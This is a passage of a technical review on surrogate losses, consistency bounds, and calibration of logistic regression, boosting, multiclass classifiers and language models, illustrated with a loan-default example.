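Two common forms of regularisation, early stopping and a cap on the total weight, don't help. Early stopping fails because Long and Servedio can rotate the data so that boosting reaches the bad minimiser in a single step. They use different data to show that the cap fails, with one example at (2γ, −γ) that counts slightly more than another at (−γ, 2γ). For small γ, the capped minimiser puts all its weight on x₁ and misclassifies the second example.

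They also tested boosting on 100 simulated data sets, each with 4,000 examples, 21 two-valued inputs and 10 per cent label noise. Before the noise was added, a simple majority vote of the inputs gave the correct class for every example. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33 per cent for AdaBoost and 30 per cent for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss.

These failures don't contradict the proofs that boosting is consistent, because those proofs assume a class rich enough to bring the surrogate risk close to the minimum over all functions. Long and Servedio explain that fitting a linear model requires choosing between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses. With an unrestricted score, every flipped label can incur the same loss, because the score can have the same magnitude everywhere.

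Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, confirm that the failure depends on the linear class. They extend the negative result to proper losses that treat the two classes differently, so changing the proper loss doesn't prevent the failure. They also give a boosting algorithm that can build decision trees as well as linear scores. On Long and Servedio's data, it can fail in the same way with linear scores, but with trees and the same convex losses it learns the Bayes classifier at any noise rate. The surrogate still contributes to the failure, because minimising the error rate directly would succeed even with linear scores. Under this kind of noise, the linear rule with the fewest expected mistakes on the noisy labels also has the fewest on the clean ones.

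### H-consistency bounds and the minimisability gap

H-consistency bounds are a recent attempt to take the model class, also called the hypothesis set (the "H"), into account. They compare a model with the best in its class instead of the best of all functions. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) develops these bounds for many losses and classes. A model's estimation error under a loss is its risk minus the lowest risk in the class.

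The bounds also involve a minimisability gap, which measures what the class loses because one model has to serve every input:

gap = (lowest risk in the class) − (average over x of the lowest conditional risk in the class at x).

The second term allows a different member of the class at each x, so the gap is never negative. If some member achieves the lowest risk in the class, the gap is zero exactly when that member minimises the conditional risk at almost every x. A class that contains the log-odds has no gap under the logistic loss.

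An H-consistency bound has the form

estimation error in 0-1 loss + 0-1 gap ≤ Γ(surrogate estimation error + surrogate gap),

where Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. If the class can produce any real score at any given x, as linear models with an unlimited intercept can, then Γ has the same form as in the earlier bounds: √(2t) for the logistic and exponential losses and t for the hinge loss, as *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) states.

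In the reversed-line example, the gaps are large:

| Loss | Lowest risk of any line | Average of the pointwise minima | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Hinge | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

The reversed line has no surrogate estimation error because it minimises the logistic risk among lines. Its estimation error in 0-1 loss is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The logistic bound on 0.8 + 0.1 is √(2 × 0.693) = 1.18, which is uninformative because 0-1 risk never exceeds 1. The hinge minimiser is also reversed, and its bound of 0.99 is close to the actual 0.9.

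For linear models with unlimited weights, the logistic bound is equivalent to Zhang's bound. At any single x, some linear model gives the log-odds, so the pointwise minima are the same as for all functions. Adding the gap to the estimation error then gives the ordinary excess risk on both sides of the bound. For other classes, Mao and colleagues show that the gap is at most the approximation error, which is the lowest risk in the class minus the lowest risk over all functions.

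The bounds say something new when the class limits the size of the scores. Suppose the intercept of a linear model lies between −K and K, and let τ = (e^K − 1)/(e^K + 1). Zhong's bound for the logistic loss then uses

- Γ(t) = √(2t) if t is at most τ²/2;
- Γ(t) = 2t/τ if t is larger.

The gap can be smaller than the approximation error here, because the pointwise minima are now taken only over scores that the class can produce. If both the slope and the intercept in the reversed-line example must lie between −1 and 1, the best line is unchanged but the logistic gap falls from 0.693 to 0.421. Γ also increases, however, and the bound is still above 1. Zhong derives similar bounds for neural networks with one hidden layer and limited weights.

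An H-consistency bound covers models that training has brought close to the best in their class, not only exact minimisers. But unless the gaps are zero, a constant remains in the bound even when the surrogate estimation error is zero. Zhong acknowledges this and cites Ben-David and colleagues to show that the limitation is real, since a guarantee without such a constant is impossible for linear models in general.

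Mohri and Zhong prove an H-consistency bound with Γ(t) = t for their linear-core losses, but this faster rate doesn't remove the constant. Those losses are convex with a negative slope at 0, so minimizing them also gives the reversed line.

A large gap doesn't always mean avoidable errors either. In the overlapping-classes example, the logistic gap is about 0.08 and the bound allows an excess error of 0.39, yet the best line has the same error rate as the Bayes classifier. The bound depends only on the size of the gap, not on whether the compromise between inputs changes the sign of any score.

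Zhong describes the gap as a property of the class and the population that we can't hope to estimate or minimise. For linear models with unlimited weights, though, a lender can at least detect a large gap. The lowest possible logistic risk is no higher than any model's risk, so if a boosted-tree model has a loss of 0.40 on a large held-out set and the best linear model has 0.48, the gap is at least about 0.08. Such comparisons can't give an upper limit, because a richer model might do better still. To find out whether the gap affects decisions, the lender also has to compare the two models' error rates on the held-out loans.

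## Overconfidence from finite and separable data

If the model class contains the log-odds, minimising the logistic risk over the whole population gives the exact class probabilities. But training minimises the average loss on a sample. Even when both the true log-odds and the model are linear in the inputs, the fitted probabilities tend to be overconfident, meaning further from 1/2 than the observed frequencies. With few loans per input, the average loss may have no finite minimiser.

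### Samples that a line can separate

A sample is linearly separable if some weight vector gives every loan a positive margin. Doubling that vector doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so repeated doubling brings the average loss as close to 0 as we like. No finite weights make the average loss exactly 0, because the logistic loss is always positive.

Suppose a lender predicts default from a single input x, which is 1 for applicants who recently missed a payment and −1 for the rest. Their default probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the true log-odds are 1.39x, and a model with score wx can represent them. The lender has data on five past loans from each group. The probability that all five applicants with x = 1 defaulted and all five with x = −1 repaid is 0.8¹⁰, or about one in nine. In that case, the average loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w grows. Gradient descent from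 w = 0 with very small steps satisfies w + e^w = t + 1, where the training time t is the step size times the number of steps.

| Training time t | Weight w | Default probability at x = 1 | Average loss on the ten loans | Population logistic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.496 | 0.585 |
| 4.4 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.924 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 2.76 |

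The model's predicted probabilities match the true ones at t = 4.4 and become less accurate as t increases further. Its error rate stays at the Bayes error of 0.2 throughout, because its decisions are the same in every row.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this logarithmic growth occurs on any separable sample. Gradient descent with a small fixed step size sends the weights to infinity at a rate proportional to ln t, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, the line that a support vector machine would choose if it allowed no mistakes. The loans closest to the boundary determine this direction because, once all margins are large, the loss on a loan is about e^(−margin). A loan with a margin of 5 then moves the weights about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10.

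The training loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction typically falls only like 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues use this slow convergence to explain why accuracy can keep improving long after the training loss is tiny, even while the loss on new data rises. The extra training can therefore help a lender only if they ignore the predicted probabilities.

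Separation is certain when the loans' input vectors are linearly independent, since some linear score then fits any set of labels. It can also happen with fewer inputs than loans. For normally distributed inputs, the ratio of inputs to examples has a sharp threshold, as Park and Lee (2026) recount in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*. In large samples, a unique finite fit almost certainly exists below the threshold, and almost certainly none exists above it. The threshold depends on how common the positive class is and how strongly the inputs predict it.

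*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with noisy labels in which samples are separable below about 2.4 examples per input variable. The undersampled medical data had about 50 patients for 24 predictors, or 2.1 patients per predictor. Separation or something close to it is therefore a likely reason that re-estimating the intercept failed to remove the bias in those data.

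Below the threshold of 2.4, a prediction of 0.75 carries no information about the outcome. The weights are so large that nearly every case gets a probability of almost 0 or 1. The few cases that get 0.75 lie almost exactly on the fitted boundary, where the true probability averages 1/2.

Large neural networks can also fit every training label. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues described overconfident image classifiers, including one with an average confidence of 87 per cent on a test set but an accuracy of only 72 per cent. Researchers explained this overconfidence by arguing that a network that already fits every training label can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights.

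### Overconfidence with many more loans than inputs

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that unregularised logistic regression is overconfident even when the model is correct and the number of examples n is much larger than the number of inputs d. They assume independent standard normal inputs, and labels drawn from a logistic model whose true weight vector has a fixed length. They let n and d grow together with d/n approaching a small constant κ.

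In this limit, for every p between 0.5 and 1, fewer than a fraction p of the cases given probability p are truly positive. When κ is small, the gap is about C_p·κ, where C_p is positive and depends on p and the length of the true weight vector. By symmetry, when p is below 0.5, the true frequency is higher than p. The expected calibration error is also of order d/n, whereas an earlier bound allowed order √(d/n).

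One simulation used n = 2,000 examples, d = 100 inputs and a true weight vector of length 1. The classes were equally common, so there were about ten positives per input, which meets a common rule of thumb for logistic regression. The fitted model was still overconfident at every level, and the theoretical curve almost matched the simulated one.

The size of the effect comes from the combined errors in the weights. Each fitted weight has a sampling variance of about 4.8/n, so with n = 2,000 the errors in the 100 weights have a total squared length of about 100 × 4.8/2,000 = 0.24, compared with 1 for the true weight vector. The fit also overstates the component in the true direction by about 5 per cent. Together, these errors make the fitted vector about 1.16 long and turn it about 25 degrees away from the true one.

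When the inputs are normally distributed, the true log-odds among cases with fitted score f are also normally distributed, here with a mean of about 0.78f and a standard deviation of about 0.42. A predicted probability of 0.8 corresponds to a fitted score of 1.39, so the true log-odds of these cases average about 1.08. The sigmoid is concave for positive scores, so the spread in log-odds lowers the average probability slightly further, to roughly 0.74.

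Classical theory does not capture this overconfidence because it holds the number of inputs d fixed while the sample size n grows. At a given p, the calibration gap then has a random part of order 1/√n, which for large n is much larger than the systematic part of order d/n. With 100 inputs and 2 million loans, the systematic gap at p = 0.8 is about 0.0001 and the random part about 0.0004, so underconfidence is nearly as likely as overconfidence. With 2,000 loans, the systematic gap is about 0.06 and the random part about 0.01.

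The distortion grows with the number of inputs. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) found that fitted coefficients averaged about 1.5 times their true values with 4,000 examples, 800 inputs and true log-odds of variance 5. An applicant with a default probability of 0.8 then gets an average fitted log-odds of 2.08, which implies a probability of 0.89. In a similar simulation, the fitted coefficients had a standard deviation of 4.75, while the classical formula predicts 2.66.

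Bai and colleagues show that the shape of the sigmoid determines whether predictions are overconfident or underconfident. They replaced it with a curve that is convex for small positive scores, matched the loss to the new curve, and got slight underconfidence for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. No such curve can give underconfidence at every level, because a curve that stays below 1 has to bend downwards somewhere.

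The proofs assume normally distributed inputs, but the effect also appeared on real images. With 25,000 training images in five classes and 3,072 features per image, logistic regression was overconfident both on the true labels and on artificial labels drawn from a fitted logistic model. The model is correctly specified for the artificial labels, so misspecification can't explain the overconfidence on them.

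### Why the training sample hides the problem

A lender can't detect this overconfidence by applying Platt scaling to the training loans. Platt scaling leaves an unregularised logistic regression unchanged on the data it was trained on, as in the overlapping-classes example, so the fitted slope is 1 whatever it would be on new applicants.

Medical statisticians often correct for this with the bootstrap. They draw a resample of n patients with replacement, refit the model to it, and compare the refitted model's performance on the resample with its performance on the original sample. The average difference estimates how much the original model's performance on its training data overstates its performance on new patients. Park and Lee prove that this correction can stay biased no matter how many resamples one draws. A resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct patients, so the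 refitted model has more predictors per distinct patient than the original. The original sample also includes the patients used to refit the model, so it is not an independent test.

The bootstrap estimate of the slope can be severely biased when the predictors carry almost no information. The scores are then mostly noise, so the correct slope on new patients is close to 0, but the bootstrap estimate approaches 1/2 when there are few predictors relative to the number of patients. Multiplying the scores by this estimate would still leave the predictions overconfident.

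Evaluating on held-out loans avoids the problem but leaves fewer loans for training. Cross-validation nearly avoids it, but the ten-fold version evaluates models trained on 10 per cent fewer loans than the final one. Park and Lee instead estimate the log loss and the Brier score on new cases from a single fit, by adjusting the fitted scores. Their theory for unregularised regression covers normally distributed inputs and some designs with binary, categorical or skewed inputs.

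### Stopping gradient descent early

In the example with ten loans, stopping at t = 4.4 would have given the exact probabilities. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for models with at least as many inputs as examples, or infinitely many. The proof assumes that the inputs are normally distributed, the labels follow a logistic model, and the true log-odds have bounded variance, so the classes overlap in the population even though a line separates them in every sample.

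For every such problem, there is a stopping time at which the excess logistic risk tends to 0 as n grows. By the relative-entropy bound, the mean squared error of the probabilities and the excess error then also tend to 0.

The proof uses the fact that gradient descent reaches a low training loss before its weights become long. Write L for the average training loss, w_t for the weights after t steps of size s, and u for any fixed weight vector. With a small enough step size,

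‖w_t − u‖²/(2st) + L(w_t) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2st).

While the training loss is at least L(u), this inequality implies ‖w_t − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖, so the norm of the weights is at most twice that of u. Training therefore stops when the training loss first reaches that of the true weights, or of a version that keeps only their most important components. At that point, the norm of the weights is still small enough for the training loss to be close to the population risk.

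If training continues to convergence, the logistic risk tends to infinity. Since the classes overlap, any line misclassifies some share of new cases, and the loss on those cases grows in proportion to the length of the weight vector. The mean squared error of the predicted probabilities also stays above a positive constant.

Fitting every training label can also make the predicted classes less accurate. Wu and colleagues consider problems with n training examples and somewhat more than n ln n inputs, only a few of which matter. Any linear classifier that fits every training label has an excess error of at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). To halve this lower bound starting from 1,000 examples, the lender would need 1,000⁴, or a trillion. With early stopping and a true weight vector of bounded length, the excess logistic risk falls at least as fast as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Zhang's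 square-root bound then limits the excess error to order n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, so halving this upper bound takes about 16 times as many examples.

This seems to conflict with the advice to keep training after the training loss is tiny. Both can hold because how well the maximum-margin direction predicts depends on the problem. When labels are noisy, a line that fits all of them must also fit the unlikely ones.

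However, the stopping time depends on the true weights, which the lender doesn't know. Wu and colleagues say their theorem is a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not a practical algorithm. The lender can instead stop when the loss on held-out loans is lowest, but the theorem does not cover that rule.

The newest result, in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026), is for two normal classes with a fixed share of labels flipped at random. The stopping rule here too depends on an unknown quantity, because it stops when the weight vector is four times as long as that of the best linear classifier. If the variances of the inputs shrink fast enough from one direction to the next, no method can reduce the excess error at a faster rate in n than this rule does.

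For example, when the i-th largest variance is proportional to 1/i², the excess error falls like n^(−2/3). With about n ln n inputs, classifiers that fit every label have excess error of at least order 1/ln n. In a simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 inputs and a tenth of the labels flipped, the excess error fell early in training and then rose. The guarantee covers only the predicted class, because the flips make the true log-odds non-linear in the inputs.

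### Penalising large weights

Adding an L2 penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss guarantees a finite minimiser. All-zero weights give an average logistic loss of ln 2 and no penalty, so the minimiser's penalty is at most ln 2, which means ‖w‖ ≤ √(2 ln 2/λ).

For the ten loans, λ = 0.144 gives the correct default probability of 0.80 at x = 1. A smaller value, λ = 0.01, regularises too little and gives an overconfident 0.97, while λ = 1 regularises too much and gives an underconfident 0.60. As with early stopping, the right amount of regularisation depends on the unknown log-odds. Zhang's consistency theorem for penalised training gives how fast λ may shrink as n grows, but not which λ to use for a given sample.

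Stopping early and penalising the weights have similar effects. Wu and colleagues prove that after t steps of size s, the weights are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised weights with λ = 1/(st), and at most 45 degrees away from them. In the example, t = 4.4 corresponds to λ = 0.23, which gives a default probability of 0.75 instead of 0.80.

In practice, the lender would choose λ by the error rate or the logistic loss on held-out loans. Clarté and colleagues compared the two choices for normal inputs and found almost the same test error. The λ with the lowest loss usually gave less overconfident probabilities, but it gave more overconfident ones when data were plentiful and labels were noisy. The error rate is a poor guide because it barely changes with the length of the weights.

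*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) studies a two-layer network whose first layer stays random, so the number of trained weights can vary independently of the number of inputs. With almost no penalty, calibration was worst when the network had just enough weights to fit every label. It improved as the network grew beyond that point, so adding parameters can reduce overconfidence.

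Choosing λ by the error rate gave the best accuracy but left the network overconfident, while choosing it by the loss gave better calibration and slightly worse accuracy. Temperature scaling largely removed this trade-off. When applied to the most accurate network, it reduced the calibration gap at a prediction of 0.75 to about 0.001 without changing any predicted class.

A more general guarantee comes from Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L_2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*. Fujisawa and Futami extend Błasiok and colleagues' theorem on penalised training to finite samples. Like the original, their version needs a class that can apply gradual adjustments to its own outputs. For kernel logistic regression on a single input, with a penalty of λ‖g‖² on the score function g and a Laplace kernel, which measures similarity by e^(−|x − x′|), the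 smooth calibration error is with high probability at most about

√λ + 30/√(nλ).

The first term bounds the calibration error on the training sample, which grows with the penalty. The second bounds the difference between the sample and the population, which shrinks as the penalty restricts the scores. The best λ for this bound is 30/√n. Even with this λ, a guaranteed error of 0.1 requires about 140 million examples, so the theorem shows the trade-off but guarantees little for samples of ordinary size.

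The single-input case matters for recalibration, where the only input is an existing model's score. With several inputs, the Laplace kernel's class is no longer closed under gradual adjustments. A weaker bound still holds, but for a fixed λ its sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/4) rather than n^(−1/2).

In experiments with one input, the calibration error was lowest at an intermediate λ, except that it fell towards 0 again when λ was so large that the model predicted the base rate for everyone. A lender should therefore not choose λ by calibration error alone.

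Regularisation also can't supply information that the sample lacks. In the case with 2,000 loans and 100 inputs, the lender could shrink the scores until applicants with a predicted default probability of 0.8 get 0.74 instead, which is their true average. But the fitted weights would still point 25 degrees away from the true ones, and about a third of these applicants would have a true default probability below 0.66 or above 0.82. Shrinking all the weights in proportion can't narrow that range, but data on more loans or reliable prior knowledge about which inputs matter can.

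## Many classes, language models and preference scores

A lender may want to distinguish more than two outcomes, such as repaying on time, repaying late and defaulting. A language model chooses its next word from a vocabulary of many thousands. Softmax cross-entropy extends the logistic loss to such problems, and its best scores are the logs of the class probabilities, up to a constant shared by all classes.

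### Softmax cross-entropy

With K classes, the model outputs K scores f₁, …, f_K and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

q_k = e^(f_k)/(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K)).

The loss is −ln q_y, where y is the class that occurs. Write p_k for the true probability of class k at a fixed input. The conditional risk is

ln(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K)) − (p₁f₁ + … + p_K f_K).

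Its slope with respect to f_k is q_k − p_k, just as the slope with two classes is σ(f) − η. All K slopes are zero exactly when q_k = p_k for every class, which means

f_k = ln p_k + a,

with the same a for every class. The excess over the lowest risk is the relative entropy KL(p‖q), which is zero only when q = p, so there are no other minimisers. The constant a is free because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. Only differences between scores matter, and f_j − f_k = ln(p_j/p_k). With two classes, f₁ − f₂ is the log-odds.

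Suppose an applicant has a 0.40 probability of repaying on time, 0.35 of repaying late and 0.25 of defaulting. The scores −0.92, −1.05 and −1.39 are optimal, and so are 1.08, 0.95 and 0.61.

The square-root bound on excess error also holds with many classes. Suppose class i is the most likely but the model predicts class j, so that q_j ≥ q_i. The mistake raises the error rate by p_i − p_j, which is at most (p_i − q_i) + (q_j − p_j). By Pinsker's inequality, this sum is at most √(2KL(p‖q)). Averaging over inputs bounds the excess error by √(2ε), where ε is the excess surrogate risk, regardless of the number of classes. In *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016) derive bounds of this kind for softmax cross-entropy and several other multiclass losses.

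### When every hinge classifier votes no

A simpler approach is to train a two-class model for each outcome to separate it from the rest, then predict the outcome with the highest score. This works with the logistic loss. For the applicant, the scores that minimize the expected loss are the log-odds of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which are −0.41, −0.62 and −1.10. All three are negative, but the most likely outcome has the highest score.

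With the hinge loss, the best score is −1 for any outcome whose probability is below 1/2, so all three classifiers give this applicant −1 and the scores don't show which outcome is most likely. On a finite sample the scores would differ slightly, but only because of estimation error. The method does pick the most likely outcome when that outcome has a probability above 1/2, because its classifier then gives 1 and the others give −1.

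Some hinge losses that train all K scores together fail on the same applicant. Each joint method in the table is named after its inventors.

| Method | Best scores for 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | Finds the likeliest class |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | −0.92, −1.05, −1.39 | yes |
| Separate logistic classifiers | −0.41, −0.62, −1.10 | yes |
| Separate hinge classifiers | −1, −1, −1 | no |
| Crammer and Singer's hinge | 0, 0, 0 | no |
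| Weston and Watkins's hinge | 1, 1, 0 | no |
| Lee, Lin and Wahba's hinge | 2, −1, −1 | yes |

Crammer and Singer's method compares the true class only with the highest-scoring wrong class, while Weston and Watkins's adds up a penalty for every wrong class. Lee, Lin and Wahba's method adds φ(−f_k) to the loss for each wrong class k and requires the scores to sum to zero. The scores that minimize its expected loss identify the most likely class but not its probability, so they would not change if that probability rose to 0.99.

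Zhang studied the general question in *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods* (2004) and in a shorter conference paper, *An Infinity-sample Theory for Multi-category Large Margin Classification*. The main requirement is that, for any class probabilities, the scores that minimise the expected surrogate loss are highest for a class with the highest probability. Under mild continuity conditions, the error rate then approaches the Bayes error as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. Zhang favours losses that split into a separate problem for each class, as the separate logistic classifiers do, because they are easy to compute in parallel. A drawback is that the fitted probabilities need not sum to 1.

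*On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods* (Tewari and Bartlett, 2007) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for consistency. Each choice of scores produces K losses, one for each class that might occur, which form a point in K-dimensional space. Minimising the conditional risk means sliding a plane, tilted according to the class probabilities, until it touches the convex hull of these points. The loss is consistent exactly when, wherever a plane touches, the class with the smallest loss is one of the most likely, and the same holds after dropping any of the classes. The hinge methods fail because planes with different tilts can touch the hull at the same corner, so the same scores can be best even when the most likely class differs.

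A binary loss that is consistent for classification may therefore lose that consistency when extended to more classes. Zhang's conference paper states that Lee, Lin and Wahba's construction is consistent for any convex φ that is bounded below and has a negative slope at 0. Tewari and Bartlett give a counterexample, φ(v) = max(1 − 2v, 2 − v, 0). It satisfies those conditions and is consistent for two classes, but its best scores for the applicant above are 1, 1 and −2, a tie between repaying on time and repaying late. The tie results from a kink at a margin of −1, which causes no problem with two classes. They credit Zhang's longer paper with ruling this out by requiring φ to be differentiable at every margin up to 0.

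A smooth loss can also fail to be consistent. Suppose the loss is e^(−f_y), where y is the true class, and the scores must sum to zero. If the class probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the scores 10, 11 and −21 have a conditional risk of about 0.00003, close to the infimum of 0, but the second class has the highest score even though the first is the most probable. The third class has probability 0, so its large negative score adds nothing to the risk, and the other two scores can both grow with either one larger.

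### What next-token training estimates

A language model takes the preceding text as its input x and outputs a softmax over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy of the actual next token, so the multiclass result applies. The best possible output is the probability of each next token in the population of text that supplied the training data. Reweighting or filtering that text changes these probabilities, as it does for loans.

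This target differs from the probability that an answer is true. Suppose 80 per cent of the documents containing the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with Canberra and 20 per cent with Sydney. A perfect language model gives Sydney a probability of 0.2, although Sydney is not the capital.

It also differs from the confidence that a model states in words. If a model writes "I am 90 per cent sure", the 90 is itself a token. Pretraining fits that token's probability to how often writers use the number in similar contexts, not to how often those writers are right.

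The same answer can also have many wordings. A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Canberra" a probability of 0.3. Its confidence in the answer is the total over all such wordings.

### From tokens to meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether this total is calibrated. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, using another language model or, for most of the mathematics, a program that extracted the final answer. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence, and counted the answer as correct if that group matched the reference answer. They ran over 650 evaluations on models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

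Nearly all the pretrained models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. The more accurate models were not better calibrated.

Their explanation builds on the relabelling theorem for calibrated classifiers. Suppose a model's main answer is right only 60 per cent of the time on questions where the model gives it a probability of 0.7. Lowering the probabilities of every wording of that answer until they total 0.6 would reduce the average cross-entropy on those questions by about 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

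A language model has to make the adjustment one token at a time, starting with the first. It can do so only if it can predict how likely each answer is before writing anything. This should be easy for a question about a capital city but hard for a mathematics problem that the model solves by writing out its reasoning. As expected, pretrained models in the experiments were calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once and underconfident when they reasoned first. In the latter case, the most common answer was almost always right on the easier problems, but a sizeable minority of samples gave a different answer.

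As a more direct test, they trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. However, the theory assumes that the test questions resemble the pretraining text. If that text repeats a popular mistake, the same mechanism would make a model confident in it.

### Entropy in long texts

Cross-entropy training always gives the model human text to continue, but in use the model continues its own text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured the effect of this change of population by comparing a model's entropy with its log loss. Entropy is the average of −ln q over text the model generates, and log loss is the same average over human text. The two are equal for a perfect model. Too much entropy goes with incoherent text and too little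 with repetition.

Each of 19 pretrained models, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose as the generated text grew longer, while the log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. An odd token makes the context for the next token less like the training text, so errors build up.

Larger models did only a little better on prose. In the newer model families, the gap between entropy and log loss shrank roughly in proportion to N^(−0.13), where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large had a gap about 26 per cent smaller. For programs the exponent was about −0.35, so the same increase in size shrank the gap by about 55 per cent.

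Cao, Valiant and Liang attribute the difference to the frequency of rare tokens. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing a token that occurred only once in m training tokens falls like m^(1/α − 1). For programs, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is −1/3. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and new rare tokens keep appearing. With an exponent of −0.1, reducing the gap tenfold takes ten billion times as much data.

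Developers usually suppress unlikely tokens or train further on instructions. Both methods lower the entropy but raise the log loss on human text. In some large models, instruction tuning pushes the entropy below the log loss. The paper proves that a procedure can remove the gap between the two without raising the log loss if it has an accurate predictor of the entropy of the text still to come, but the procedure is too slow to use.

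### How reinforcement changes calibration

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. For mathematics and programming, the reward is commonly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one is not a proper loss. Suppose three candidate answers are correct with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the model chooses them with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃. The expected reward is 0.40q₁ + 0.35q₂ + 0.25q₃. Matching the true probabilities gives an expected reward of 0.345, but always choosing the first answer gives 0.40. If we then sampled 50 answers from the model, all 50 would agree, and the model would appear certain of an answer that has a 40 per cent chance of being correct. Maximizing this reward, like minimizing the binary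 hinge loss, identifies the most likely answer but not its probability.

Experiments show the expected loss of calibration, though it is rarely so extreme. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many models tuned to follow instructions were overconfident. They also found that the pretrained version of one Mistral model, and a version fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a version trained further by direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B with correctness rewards on mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose during training, and its calibration error on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 0.312 to 0.362. That increase is modest and comes from a single small test, but it is in the predicted direction.

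*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies another cause of overconfidence in instruction-tuned models, which rate an answer as more likely to be right when it appears as their own. Benchmarks also encourage guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

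A reward can include a proper score instead. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, which rewards the model based on both its answer and its stated confidence s. A simple example is the reward c − (s − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If an answer is correct with probability p, the best confidence is s = p, which gives an average reward of p². The first of the three candidates then gets 0.16 and the second 0.12, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Without the first term, the model could get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing methods of this kind improved calibration but lowered accuracy.

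### The confidence that models state

Users of commercial models often can't see token probabilities, so in recent studies researchers ask models to state their confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. Stated confidence averaged 88 per cent and accuracy averaged 79 per cent.

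The error depended strongly on difficulty. In one task, a model had to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, then state the chance that its guess was within a given number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the stated chance averaged 34 per cent and the true chance, from official life tables, averaged 10 per cent. When it had to be within 20 years, the averages were 81 and 92 per cent. Stated confidence rose less than accuracy as the questions got easier, so the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Models trained to reason at length had an average calibration error of 0.04 on this task, against 0.15 for the others.

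Newer models can do well on questions of moderate difficulty. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question.

Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25 per cent. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always states 70 per cent is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21. The worst result, 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, does indicate poor calibration, because no calibrated model can score above 0.25.

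Prompts also affect calibration. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asked GPT, Claude and Gemini models to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. Its prompts improved every model's calibration, and the newer models' judgements agreed more closely with their stated confidence.

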